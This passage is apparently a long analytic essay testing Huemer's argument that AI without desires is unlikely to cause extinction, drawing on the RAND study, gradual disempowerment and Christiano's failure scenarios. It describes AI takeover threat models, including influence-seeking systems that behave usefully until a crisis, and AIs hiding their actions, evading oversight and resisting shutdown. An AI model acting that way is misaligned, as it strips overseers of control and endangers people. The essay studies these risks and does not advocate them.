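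But the answer can depend on how you list the possibilities. In *Here, I solve the problem of induction for you*, another post on his blog, Huemer imagines a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to 2 inches, and asks how likely it is that a cube's sides are shorter than 1 inch. If all lengths are equally probable, the answer is 1/2. But a cube with 1-inch sides has a volume of 1 cubic inch, and the largest cube has a volume of 8 cubic inches, so if all volumes are equally probable, the answer is 1/8.

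Huemer's solution, which he defended in 2009 in *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic*, is to spread the probability evenly over the possibilities that explain the rest. In one of his examples, someone draws a marble, which may be red, blue or green, and turns a lamp on if the marble is red and makes sure it is off otherwise. Huemer spreads the probability evenly over the three colours, because the colour explains whether the lamp is on. He therefore gives the lamp a 1/3 probability of being on, rather than the 1/2 you would get by treating on and off as equally likely.

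He does not apply this rule to AI, but it seems to count against the first version of his argument. A machine's actions are like the state of the lamp. Something inside the machine explains them, so we shouldn't start by treating every sequence of actions as equally probable. The second version fits the rule better, because a network's weights help to explain its actions. But training explains those weights. Engineers do draw the network's weights at random before training starts. We therefore need to know the share of these starting points from which training would produce a lethal network, and nobody can find that by counting finished networks.

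The two shares can be very different. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) estimates the chance of getting Pythia 31M, a small language model, or one that behaves almost identically, by drawing weights at random from the distribution that supplied its starting weights. That chance is about one in 1 followed by 360 million zeros, yet training produced the model.

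Huemer could fairly answer that training selects for good predictions and that nothing in the loss function rewards killing people. He discusses only weights that minimise the loss, so he may mean that very few low-loss networks are lethal. Even this narrower count can mislead. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, discuss a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 of the 100 million possible problems. Of all the ways to answer the full set that get those 992 right, almost all get most of the other problems wrong. Counting would lead us to expect the network to fail on new problems, but networks trained this way do learn to solve them.

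Belrose and Pope were attacking a pessimistic argument that training will probably produce AI systems that secretly plan to gain power, because so many different goals would lead a system to do that. Their objection works equally well against the reassuring argument that training is unlikely to produce a lethal network because such networks are rare among all possible ones. That rarity is a poor substitute for evidence about what training tends to produce, which we still need. The objection doesn't show that lethal networks are likely.

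### What Huemer concedes

Huemer thinks that AI without desires might in some ways be more dangerous than a conscious being, because it makes mistakes that no person would make. His argument sets no limit on how many people such mistakes could kill in separate accidents.

He also concedes that a computer error could cause a war, and computers have already come close to causing one. On 9 November 1979, the North American Aerospace Defense Command reported a Soviet missile attack to Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*, Brzezinski was about to ring the president when he learned that the warning was false. Routine testing of an overloaded computer system had apparently caused it.

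A person stopped a similar mistake in 1983, when a computer wrongly detected an American launch and the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov decided not to alert his superiors. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, recalls his decision but warns against relying on people to catch such errors, citing an incident involving the US military that came to light in September 2026. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, complains that the technology industry is too busy imagining doomsdays to pay attention to a real danger that arose between nuclear powers. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, argue that current systems could contribute to a nuclear war by speeding up escalation and overwhelming leaders with information during a crisis.

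This concession creates a problem for Huemer's argument. An error that starts a war does not have to produce the whole lethal sequence, because governments have already built the missiles, chosen the targets and trained the crews. Suppose that people supplied 38 of the 40 steps in the worked example, and that only one in 20 options would work at each of the other two. A random chooser would then have a 1 in 400 chance of succeeding. The real probability of a war by mistake may be very different, but the example shows how much more likely random success becomes when people have already completed most of the steps. Huemer can still reply that a war would leave survivors, but his conclusion would then depend on war being unable to kill everyone, rather than on the error being improbable.

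His third concession is that a machine with genuine desires might kill everyone, so the narrow-path argument offers no reassurance about a machine that turns out to have them.

### The assumption that only desire can select a lethal path

The third premise is the most open to doubt. Huemer mentions errors and unusual inputs, but treats extinction without desires as a matter of luck. This would be reasonable if only desire could pick out a lethal path from among the others. The third premise depends on that assumption, but he neither states it nor argues for it.

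If the assumption is true, the argument is very strong, and the exact numbers hardly matter. Even if lethal sequences were a billion times more common than in the worked example, the random chooser's chance of finding one would be only 10⁻¹³. If the plan took 80 steps instead of 40, with the same share of acceptable options at each, the chance would fall to about 10⁻⁴⁴. The fact that software often goes wrong would not weaken the argument, because it would have to go wrong an absurd number of times. The machine's speed and knowledge would not matter much either, because with nothing to direct its choices, it could not use them to stay on the path.

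But desire is not obviously the only thing that can direct choices. Any process that picks options by a criterion instead of at random is a form of selection, and a fairly small improvement at each step has a huge effect over a long sequence. The random chooser in the example picks an acceptable option about 28 per cent of the time. A machine that did so 90 per cent of the time would complete the lethal sequence in about 1.5 per cent of attempts, and one that did so 99 per cent of the time in about 67 per cent. Going from 28 to 90 per cent roughly triples the chance of getting through each step, but it makes extinction more than 10²⁰ times as likely, even though the lethal sequences are just as rare as before. This calculation doesn't depend on whether the machine wants anything.

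Evolution is an example of selection without desire. The forum post *counting arguments in ai safety* considers all the possible sets of DNA that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, and supposes that a vanishingly small fraction of these organisms would have legs. Someone who knew only this fraction would be astonished to learn how many of the intelligent animals on Earth have legs. Evolution favoured legs because they were useful. The example shows that a small share of the possibilities need not mean a small probability, even when nothing in the process has a desire. It does not show that a computer without desires could select its actions well enough to defeat determined human opposition.

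Huemer could defend his assumption by counting every form of selection as desire. He would then have to say that evolution and chess programs have desires, but his argument is about desires like ours.

A machine with no desires could also cause extinction if a person who wanted everyone dead used it to plan and carry out the killing. Huemer takes human misuse very seriously, so he would presumably accept this. But then the third premise is false as it stands. It needs to exclude machines that people deliberately direct towards extinction, as well as machines with desires of their own.

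### What would break each premise

The first premise would be false if there were a simple way to kill everyone, such as a single action that would leave people no time to respond or would work no matter how they responded. Even if there is no such action, the premise offers little reassurance when people carry out most of the plan, as they would in a war.

Lethal sequences of actions are probably not common among all possible sequences, so the second premise is hard to refute directly. But they might be common among the sequences that a powerful machine would actually carry out. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) makes a similar claim about a plan drawn at random from all those that would achieve some extremely ambitious technological goal, such as running a detailed simulation of a human brain at high speed. It predicts that carrying out the plan would very probably kill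 everyone, because most plans that succeed at something so difficult also gather resources and remove threats. On this view, the danger comes from the sequences of actions themselves, not from "agents" or self-awareness.

MIRI and Huemer could both be right about how common lethal sequences are. Suppose that 10³⁰ of the 10⁵² sequences in the example achieve the technological goal, and that 90% of those also kill everyone. Lethal sequences still make up only about 10⁻²² of the total. But if a machine selects a sequence because it achieves the goal, and has no preference among those that do, it has a 90% chance of killing everyone, even if neither the machine nor anyone else wants that.

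One clear example of a system without desires reliably reaching a narrow target while capable opponents tried to stop it would refute the third premise. A thermostat doesn't qualify, because its target is easy to reach and nobody plans against it. Given a real counterexample, Huemer could no longer treat extinction caused by an AI without desires as pure luck, and he would need some reason to think that the system's targets were safe. The counterexample would not show that extinction was likely, since a system can be very good at reaching harmless targets.

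The fourth premise is most plausible for errors that disable a machine or scramble what it does, and less so for errors that leave its abilities intact. Suppose that a program scores its options with a formula, and a programmer types a minus sign instead of a plus. The program will choose as skilfully as before, but it will choose what it should have avoided. An unfamiliar input can have a similar effect. The program that kept gathering shields when there were no monsters was still good at gathering them. But a mistake that leaves a machine's abilities intact makes extinction likely only if the machine now pursues something that it would kill everyone to achieve, or that it could not achieve without killing everyone.

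The version about weights would fail if ordinary training for useful work tended to produce networks that became lethal in some later situation. Such networks could still be a tiny fraction of all low-loss networks, just as networks that can add are a tiny fraction of those that fit the 992 examples.

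## Whether killing everyone takes a plan

Huemer's first premise is that killing everyone requires a complicated plan, with counter-measures against whatever people do to survive. Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, researchers at the RAND Corporation, tested a similar claim in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025). They looked for ways an AI could kill every human and found that this would be extremely hard, and that none of the ways they examined could happen by accident.

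### The RAND study

Vermeer describes the project in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, published in Scientific American. The team started with the sceptical hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. They then tried to disprove it. They considered only the complete disappearance of the species, so the collapse of civilisation would not have been enough.

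RAND researchers considered nuclear war, engineered disease and deliberate heating of the climate. They found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons, because even a war that used every warhead would probably leave survivors. They could not rule out extinction by disease, but could not tell whether it was likely. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes their conclusion that deliberate heating is a true extinction threat and might refute their hypothesis, although it was unclear how AI would help to bring it about.

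The difficulty in all three cases is killing the last few survivors. Vermeer points out that a disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. A catastrophe would have to kill about 99.99995 per cent of the world's 8.2 billion people to leave only 4,000.

The team concluded that an AI would need four things to succeed:

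- the objective of causing extinction;
- control over the physical systems that create the threat;
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough;
- the ability to keep running without people to maintain it.

The last of these matters because society would collapse long before everyone was dead, and the AI would still have to reach communities that had cut themselves off. Vermeer writes that the attempt would fail if the AI lacked any of the four.

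These findings support Huemer, but the team asked only whether an AI could succeed if it tried to kill everyone. People who disagree about how likely an AI is to adopt that objective can all accept the findings. The team also did not need to decide whether the objective would be a genuine desire.

Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally. No current system seems to be close. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that today's systems could not cause humanity to lose control. They would have to get much better at planning over long periods, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. Axios adds that some AI agents have recently acted autonomously and maliciously, so this conclusion may not stay true for long.

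The argument that extinction requires an objective has a gap. In the climate case, the team reasoned that nobody could do the necessary manufacturing unintentionally, because whoever did it would have to hide it from other people. That holds as long as other people could stop the manufacturing once they noticed it. If they had already lost that power, secrecy would be unnecessary, and the heating could be a by-product of something else, as most pollution is.

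The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns about such dangers, also objects that the study overlooks loss of control. *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025) argues that conquerors seldom kill everyone in the territory they want. The Netherlands surrendered to Germany in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01 per cent of the population. An AI that gained control over people could then cause their extinction by any method and over any length of time. The Observatory adds that the RAND team gave no reason why an advanced AI would use only the three methods they studied.

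The Rotterdam figure is misleading because it leaves out the other casualties of a five-day invasion by an army that was already winning. Still, ruling people is surely easier than killing all of them. The problem is the Observatory's claim that extinction could follow "if desired". An AI that had taken control would no longer need to outwit the people trying to stop it, but something would still have to make it kill them or make the world uninhabitable for them.

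### Extinctions that nobody planned

Many species have died out without anyone planning it. Biologists estimate that the amphibian chytrid fungus, which infects the skin of frogs and salamanders, has driven dozens of species to extinction. The fungus has no plans, and the people who helped spread it around the world by trading live animals did not mean to kill frogs.

The passenger pigeon died out through ordinary commerce. North America had billions of these birds in the early nineteenth century. Hunters killed them for meat, settlers cleared the forests where they nested, and the last known bird died in a zoo in 1914. The hunters planned how to find the flocks and catch as many birds as possible, but they did not aim to wipe out the species, and its extinction ended their trade.

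*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, describes how one species can drive another extinct. It can compete for the same resources, hunt or consume the other species, or change the environment so much that the other cannot survive. The species that causes the extinction does not have to be more intelligent. In the Late Devonian period, the spread of plants changed the atmosphere and probably helped cause a mass extinction in which three-quarters of all species disappeared, including many that were more intelligent than plants.

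Extinction therefore does not always require a plan. But Huemer's premise is about people, who differ from pigeons and frogs. Large numbers alone give a species little protection, as the pigeons show. Being widely dispersed helps more, since many of the lost frogs lived only in small areas, whereas people live on every continent and in almost every climate. The most important difference is that people can find out what is killing them and do something about it.

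Some disasters are too big for any response to help. *Extinction of the human species*, an academic review of possible causes, notes that some cataclysms in the Earth's past might have wiped people out if they had happened today. An asteroid doesn't have to overcome people's defences if nobody can shelter from its effects. The RAND team's work suggests that an accidental nuclear war would not be a disaster of this kind. Without a disaster that big, an unplanned extinction would require people to lose their ability to respond, and several writers on AI have described how that could happen.

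### How people could lose the ability to respond

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of their civilisation without any AI systems conspiring to take it. Human interests are served partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because economies and governments need people. Wages make up about 60 per cent of American national income, and consumer spending about 70 per cent, so most companies depend on people to do the work and buy what they produce. Governments need taxpayers, and even a dictator needs soldiers who will carry out orders.

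AI could remove that need. A company that replaced its staff with cheaper, faster AI systems would have an advantage over one that did not, and a country that automated its army might have one over its rivals. As wages fell, governments would come to rely on taxing the profits of AI companies. Kulveit and colleagues compare such governments to states that live on oil revenue, which tend to pay less attention to their citizens because they depend less on them. If police forces and armies were also automated, a government could ignore protests without worrying that its soldiers would refuse to fire.

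Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people remain comfortable, perhaps living on investments or a basic income, but have little influence over the direction of the economy or the government. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet their basic needs even as the world gets richer. AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, or companies stop maintaining the supply chains people depend on because serving machines is more profitable. Kulveit and colleagues think absolute disempowerment could plausibly end in extinction.

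Unlike the standard argument for extinction, this one does not require an AI with a goal that its designers did not intend. Each AI system could do exactly what its owner asked, and the harm would come from the combined effect of many requests. The AI systems also need no desires of their own, because the argument relies only on human ones, such as an investor's wish for a better return or a general's wish not to fall behind.

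### A route to starvation

*Gradual Disempowerment* describes the general process. For a detailed story that ends in mass death, we can turn to Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*. They use "omnicide" for the killing of all or almost all humans, and sort possible cases by who, if anyone, had an intent to kill. The intent might belong to a state, another institution, a few individuals or an AI. In the remaining category, nobody has it. Their example of unintentional omnicide goes roughly like this:

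1. Companies hand their correspondence to language models, and humanoid robots become common in homes and on the streets.
2. Many people come to think of their robots as friends. Some countries give robots legal rights, and later let them stand for election.
3. Robots join the workforce as legal persons and overtake people in almost every job. They become the main producers and consumers, and people become a minority of voters.
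4. Farming becomes less profitable than covering the land with solar panels and other infrastructure for machines. Food supplies shrink, and pollution that is harmless to machines gets worse.
5. People protest but have no economic or political power. Machines kill those who turn to violence, and within a few years most of the others starve.

The fourth step is crucial, and it can happen through ordinary business decisions. Suppose a field feeds 20 people, who can together pay $6,000 a year to use it, and a power company offers the owner $10,000. The owner rents it to the power company. Normally, losing farmland would raise food prices, which would make farming more profitable and bring land back into farming. But this works only if hungry people have money to spend. If they have lost their wages, their hunger has no effect on the price, and the owner of the next field makes the same choice.

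Nobody in this example plans to starve anyone. At each step somebody chooses the more profitable option, and this selection leads to the lethal outcome without a series of unlikely accidents. The probability of 10⁻²² from the random chooser example therefore does not apply to a process like this.

The story is less convincing about how everyone would die. People who own farmland do not have to rent it to anyone, however much a power company offers, and they can eat what they grow. They would starve only if somebody took their land, poisoned it, or taxed them until they sold it. Critch and Tsimerman make this easier by giving robots a majority of the votes, but their story still adds a political decision to what began as an economic process.

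The protesters' deaths are also a problem for a story with no intent to kill. The robots kill them deliberately, "as pests", and this is the sort of counter-measure that Huemer says a plan would need. Critch and Tsimerman count an omnicide as intentional if it grows out of an intent to kill even some people. Their story may still count as unintentional because the famine has other causes, but people might have stopped the famine if the machines had not defeated them. However, the machines would not need a plan to exterminate humanity, since security systems that defended each site against intruders might be enough.

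The story is supposed to show how all humans could die, but it ends with the deaths of most of those who remain. The difference matters whether the process is slow or sudden. A population of 8.2 billion that halved every 25 years would fall below 4,000 in about 525 years without ever appearing to be under attack. But a famine usually eases as people die, because fewer people share the remaining food. This one would kill everyone only if the machines kept taking more land or made the whole planet uninhabitable, as in MIRI's example of machinery that produces too much waste and heat. If the machine economy left a few valleys or islands alone, some people could live there indefinitely.

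Critch and Tsimerman leave out extinction through falling birth rates, which would not involve killing anyone. Such a decline might begin if people came to prefer the company of machines. To cause extinction, it would have to affect every community, because any group that kept having large families would make up a larger share of each generation.

### Slow damage followed by a sudden collapse

Other scenarios without a planner end in a sudden collapse. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts the "decisive" catastrophe that a superintelligence might cause with an "accumulative" one, in which many smaller harms weaken society until some event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover.

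Her example is set in 2040. Convincing fakes have made public debate nearly impossible, automation has eliminated almost 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the world economy has split into rival blocs. Then a cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash the financial markets, riots break out, and faults in AI systems spread to hospitals and communication networks. Governments are too weak and distrustful to co-operate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

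The cyberattack is deliberate, but the attackers do not have to foresee its consequences, let alone plan them. An accident might start a similar cascade. Kasirzadeh compares such cascades to the failure of one power station that brings down an electrical grid. A small fault can have enormous effects if other systems pass it on, as when a war starts by mistake.

But the effects she describes fall short of extinction. She considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected. COVID-19, for example, began in one region and quickly disrupted economies everywhere. This is a good reason to think that a collapse could be worldwide, but not that it would kill everyone, since the communities that depended least on the global economy would lose the least. The blackouts would also shut down many of the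 AI systems, which would tend to remove the cause of the collapse. Kasirzadeh's conclusion can still be correct, because she counts an unrecoverable decline as an existential catastrophe even if people survive it.

According to the RAND report, as quoted by The Sociable, the risk of extinction could be high even if enough people survived the first catastrophe, because a small population would be far more vulnerable to the next one. This would not require a plan either, but it would require a second disaster, and people might have centuries to recover before it came.

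One scenario in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures* falls between an accident and a plan. Rival states give their drone fleets fixed rules about when to attack. Under these rules, each attack triggers a larger response, and the fighting continues even as the people in each country die out, killing almost all humans. Critch and Tsimerman classify this as intentional because the states intend to kill their enemies. But no state intends to kill everyone, and each presumably wanted its own citizens to live.

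### Christiano's two endings

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes a slow failure, which he calls going out "with a whimper", and a sudden one, which he calls going out "with a bang". Only the sudden failure depends on AI systems that pursue influence.

The slow failure happens because AI is easier to train on things people can measure. A police force, for example, might use AI to reduce the number of reported crimes. At first this also reduces actual crime, but later the system finds that it can lower the number further by suppressing complaints and giving people a false sense of security. Companies and legislatures make similar mistakes, and people try to correct them until the system as a whole is too complicated for anyone to understand. People gradually lose the ability to influence where society is going, although many of them get richer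 for a while.

The sudden failure begins when training produces systems that seek to expand their own influence. They would do well in training because performing the task well is a good way to gain influence. They would behave usefully until a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack left people unable to recover from a widespread failure of automation. A few systems would go wrong, the disturbance would cause others to fail, and the influence-seeking systems would have no more reason to co-operate. *What failure looks like* argues that people would probably be unable to get rid of these systems afterwards.

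Carl Shulman, another researcher, complained in the comments that readers could miss that these systems would control robot armies. Christiano agreed that the armies were an important part of the sudden failure, but he did not expect the slow failure to involve killing, at least in the short term. He argued that people can probably train systems not to kill anyone, because killing is easy to recognise, but that it is harder to train them to avoid subtler harms that people cannot detect. Christiano wrote that people should worry about their AI killing everyone only if training might give it goals of its own.

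Christiano and Huemer both think everyone is unlikely to be killed unless something is directed at an outcome that people stand in the way of. They disagree about whether it must have genuine desires. Christiano's influence-seeking systems need only a strong tendency to do whatever increases their influence. Shulman doubted that the slow failure would last long. If people still had fairly trustworthy AI, he expected them to use it to repair the damage, and if they did not, he expected them to lose control almost completely.

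### Whether people would let it happen

All the gradual routes depend on people failing to stop something that happens in front of them over years or decades. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička thinks this makes them unlikely to unfold as described. He objects that Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, includes feedback that makes matters worse but leaves out feedback that would slow the process. People interpret technological change and form political movements in response, and the mere expectation of very powerful AI might cause a major social conflict before the AI arrived.

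The criticism is not entirely fair to Kulveit and colleagues, who ask why people would not notice what was happening and organise against it. They answer that each remedy relies more on another institution that is under the same pressure. If governments supported people who had lost their jobs, for example, people would depend on the government for income just when it no longer depended on them for taxes. Countries that slowed down would also risk falling behind others. This explains why resistance might fail, but not why it would fail everywhere. Jedlička is right that people have reversed many trends in the past, but his point is little comfort, since a violent conflict over AI could itself be a catastrophe.

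Richards and colleagues give a more concrete reason for optimism. AI systems depend on people to mine metals, build power stations, make computer chips and lay cables. They could do without people only if all this work were automated, which Richards and colleagues expect to take a long time because robotics advances more slowly than software. Each major step would give people a chance to intervene.

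They also suggest that a superintelligent AI would recognise its dependence on people and try to keep them alive. That may be true of an AI that makes plans, but an unplanned process cannot recognise anything. It could kill the people who kept it going and then break down, as the pigeon hunters' trade did, but some people, unlike the pigeons, would probably still be alive. Dependence on human labour therefore offers some protection against unplanned extinction until automation is almost complete.

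After that, the protection disappears. The opportunities to intervene help only if people take them, and a new automated mine or chip factory would look like an ordinary improvement in efficiency. On the gradual routes, no machine has to devise countermeasures against human resistance, because people give up the means of resisting for reasons that seem good at the time. In his premise, Huemer assumes that people can still fight back.

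### How far each route reaches

The routes differ in what drives them and in how close they come to killing everyone.

| Route | What drives it | Most plausible end | What extinction would also require |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacks in the RAND study | An actor trying to cause extinction | Catastrophe with survivors | All four capabilities, including the means to reach isolated groups |
| Christiano's slow failure | Targets that are easy to measure | Loss of control | Systems that kill people despite training against it |
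| Christiano's sudden failure | Systems that seek influence | Loss of control, possibly extinction | Systems that gain by killing people or by taking what they need to live |
| Gradual disempowerment (Kulveit and colleagues) | Competition between companies and between states | Loss of control | The loss of human property and of access to necessities |
| Starvation (Critch and Tsimerman) | Profit, with machines that defend the land they use | Near-extinction | Machines that occupy or poison every habitable place |
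| Accumulating crises (Kasirzadeh) | Many separate harms and a trigger | Collapse with survivors | A later disaster that kills the survivors |

The judgements in the third column are rough, and those about the gradual routes rest on stories and general reasoning rather than measurements. Even so, the routes without a planner tend to stop before the last survivors die. To kill everyone, something would have to hunt down every survivor, which would take a plan of the kind Huemer describes, or the environment would have to become uninhabitable, which would not take a plan provided that people had already lost the power to protect themselves.

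His premise is therefore plausible for AI systems in a world where people still run the farms, power stations and armies, but much weaker in one where machines do all of that work.

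## Whether a system without desires can steer to a narrow target

Evolution and chess programs both reach very unlikely outcomes without needing desires like ours. This counts against Huemer's third premise, which holds only if a machine needs a desire to guide it through a long series of choices.

### Sampling and selection

You can open a combination lock by trying settings at random until one works. This is sampling, and each try's chance of success depends only on what share of the settings open the lock. A safe-cracker who can feel a faint click when each dial reaches the right number can use selection instead. She tries the positions of one dial, keeps the one that clicks and moves on to the next. The lock has as many wrong settings as before, but she can open it in minutes.

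In the earlier worked example, about 10³⁰ of the 10⁵² possible sequences of actions end in extinction, so a random draw finds one with a probability of about 10⁻²². An essay called *Measuring Optimization Power* gives a way to express how much selection it would take to do better. Count the outcomes that are at least as good, by whatever criterion the process uses, as the one it reached. Divide the total number of possible outcomes by this count, and take the logarithm to base 2. The result is in bits:

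log₂(10⁵² / 10³⁰) = log₂ 10²² ≈ 73.

Each bit halves the remaining possibilities, so 73 bits over 40 steps is about 1.8 halvings per step. At that rate, between five and six of the 20 options available at each step are acceptable, so a criterion that always picked one of the best five would be enough.

This measure is easy to abuse. A boulder that rolls down a hillside comes to rest in one exact spot out of millions, and someone who chose that spot as the target afterwards could credit the boulder with a great deal of selection. *Draft introduction to optimization* acknowledges that you can take whatever path a system followed and declare that the system was aiming for it. To avoid this, we have to name the target before we watch and check that the system reaches it from different starting points.

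### How much feedback a search needs

If a machine can score each option in the worked example for progress towards the target, it can examine all 20 options at each of the 40 steps, which takes 40 × 20 = 800 evaluations. If it stops at the first acceptable option at each step, it needs about 140 evaluations on average, because each option has a 28 per cent chance of being acceptable.

The search gets much harder if feedback comes less often. If the machine gets feedback only after every ten steps, it has to guess all ten at once, and it has to do this successfully four times, with each random guess succeeding about once in 316,000 attempts.

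| When the machine learns whether it is on course | Average number of attempts |
|---|---|
| After every step | About 140 |
| After every 10 steps | About 1.3 million |
| After every 20 steps | About 200 billion |
| Only at the end | About 10²² |

A computer that made a billion attempts a second would finish the third search in a few minutes, but the last would take about 300,000 years. Huemer's argument treats every machine without desires as if it were running the search in the bottom row. But the calculation doesn't require the score to come from a desire, and a formula, a trained network or a person could provide it.

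People's reactions make less difference to a search than they do to a random chooser. A machine can wait to see what people do and then search again from there, so it still examines only 20 options at each step and doesn't have to prepare for each of the trillion or so series of responses in the worked example. The "specific counter-measures" that Huemer mentions on Fake Nous need not exist until the machine searches for them.

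The calculation assumes that the scores are accurate and that failed attempts have no consequences. Both assumptions are doubtful for a plan to kill everyone. An option can look like progress and lead to a dead end, and a machine that tested its options by carrying them out would alert people with its first failure. It would have to test them in a model of the world, or apply skills it had learned from other tasks. Huemer could reasonably object that nobody will train a machine by letting it practise causing extinction, so it may lack the frequent, reliable feedback on which the small numbers depend. But this objection concerns the quality of the machine's model, which a desire would not improve.

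### Evolution with and without intermediate rewards

An experiment on computer programs shows how much intermediate feedback matters. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) studied populations of "digital organisms", short programs that copy themselves with occasional random errors. Programs that could perform certain logical operations on numbers received extra computing time, which let them copy themselves faster. The hardest operation was to compare two binary numbers and report every position where they matched, which takes many instructions in the right arrangement.

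The hardest operation evolved in 23 of 50 populations when the experimenters also rewarded simpler ones, but in none of 50 when they rewarded only the hardest. The programs needed some useful stages along the way, but Lenski and colleagues found that no particular stage was essential and that different populations evolved the operation by different routes.

Neither the programs nor the process that selected them had desires. The experimenters did want to see a complex operation evolve, and they chose the rewards, but natural evolution produced eyes and wings without experimenters.

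A better reply for Huemer is that evolution is slow, and that when it produced animals that could get around new obstacles within a single lifetime, it seems to have done so by giving them desires. A person who wants a hot meal will look for another way to get one when the fire goes out. Perhaps this faster kind of steering requires desires. To test that, we need a system without desires that responds to a clever opponent as events unfold.

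### Deep Blue

The world chess champion Garry Kasparov told an interviewer in 1989, "Never shall I be beaten by a machine!" He thought chess required intuition and imagination. In the first game of a 1996 match, an early version of IBM's Deep Blue offered him a pawn for no immediate gain. Kasparov called it "a wonderful and extremely human move", and lost the game. He won that match but lost another to an improved Deep Blue the following year. Yudkowsky and Soares retell the story in *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, an essay on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

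Deep Blue chose each move by generating its possible moves, Kasparov's possible replies, its own replies to those, and so on, examining up to about 200 million positions a second. A formula scored the position at the end of each line. The program then worked backwards, assuming that Kasparov would always choose the reply that was worst for the program. If his possible replies to move A led to scores of 1 and 9, and his possible replies to move B led to 3 and 4, then A was worth 1 and B was worth 3, so the program played B. After Kasparov's actual reply, it searched again.

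Deep Blue's engineers wrote and understood all of its code, and no part of that code was a love of chess or a wish to beat anybody. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a promising young player who lost all motivation would play much worse, because people rely on motivation to play well. They argue that expecting Deep Blue to play badly without motivation is a mistake, like expecting a robotic arm to fail because it has no blood.

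A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, so there are about 10⁶² ways to choose 40 moves in a row. Someone who chose at random would have almost no chance of beating Kasparov. Deep Blue beat him, reaching a rare outcome against one of the most capable opponents alive, which is the kind of counterexample that would refute Huemer's third premise. Huemer can't reply that Deep Blue wanted to win in Dennett's sense, because his own argument is about desires like ours.

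The desire to win belonged to IBM's engineers, who wrote Deep Blue's formula for scoring chess positions with that goal in mind. Their desire explains where the program's target came from, but not how the program hit it, since wanting to win would not have enabled any of them to beat Kasparov. A machine can therefore take a target from people and find its own way there.

A stronger reply is that chess is a very easy world to search. The rules never change, both players see the whole board, and counting the pieces gives a rough idea of who is winning. After the 1996 match, Kasparov said he had tried not to give the computer "any concrete goal to calculate toward", because without one it drifted and got into trouble. This deprived it of useful scores. An AI acting in the physical world might also drift if it had no reliable way to tell whether it was making progress. So Deep Blue shows that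 a system can select a narrow path without desires, but it is weak evidence about how hard it is to steer outside a game.

### The Outcome Pump

Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) describes a hypothetical device with no mind, the Outcome Pump, which contains a tiny time machine. Its user specifies an outcome, and the device resets time unless that outcome occurs. If the user specifies heads and tosses a coin, the coin comes up heads without violating the laws of physics.

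The user can also set different chances of a reset for different outcomes. If an outcome would ordinarily have probability p, and the device resets time with probability r when it occurs, its new probability is proportional to

p × (1 − r).

If a coin has a 99 per cent chance of a reset on heads and a 1 per cent chance on tails, the probability of getting heads without a reset is 0.5 × 0.01 and the probability of getting tails without one is 0.5 × 0.99, so the odds are 99 to 1 in favour of tails. To make an outcome with a probability of 10⁻²² more likely than not, the device would have to never reset after that outcome and reset after any other with a probability greater than 1 − 10⁻²². Yudkowsky supposes that the time machine breaks down if asked for too unlikely an outcome.

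In the story, your elderly mother is trapped in a burning building and you are in a wheelchair. You point the device at her photograph and set it so that the chance of a reset falls as she gets further from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body far from the centre, which satisfies the setting. The device runs through possible futures and keeps one that scores well, but it has no information about whether you want her alive.

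The device also has an Emergency Regret Button. If anyone presses it, the device almost always resets time, which should prevent any outcome that the user would hate. As the user reaches for the button, a burning beam falls and crushes them. The reset rule allows this future because it allows any future in which nobody presses the button, whether the user is satisfied or just can't reach it. The device has no interest in its own survival and no representation of the user as a threat, although an onlooker might think that it had defended itself.

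Yudkowsky was writing about how much information it takes to specify what people value. In a note added in May 2024, he stressed that the example is not about an AI and that he was not predicting that an AI would fail to understand human wishes. The example still bears on Huemer's premise because the device steers perfectly without a mind.

The Pump is much weaker evidence about real machines than Deep Blue is. It judges each whole future only at the end, as in the bottom row of the table, and it succeeds only because a time machine gives it as many attempts as it needs. A real system gets far fewer. The story shows that steering does not by definition involve wanting, but it leaves open the practical question of whether anyone can build a powerful steering system.

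### Soares's thesis about long tasks

In 2023, Soares argued that the ability to complete long tasks goes together with wanting in the behaviourist sense. AI systems at the time were poor at large engineering projects and at writing a series of novels with careful foreshadowing, and they showed little sign of wanting anything. Soares thought these were more or less the same fact. He wrote that an AI that succeeded at long tasks without more of this kind of wanting would be a contradiction, or at least extremely surprising.

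His reason was that the world is large and full of surprises, so anything that reliably completes a difficult project has to notice when something has gone wrong, find a way around it and return to the same target. Wanting, in the behaviourist sense, means returning to the same target despite obstacles.

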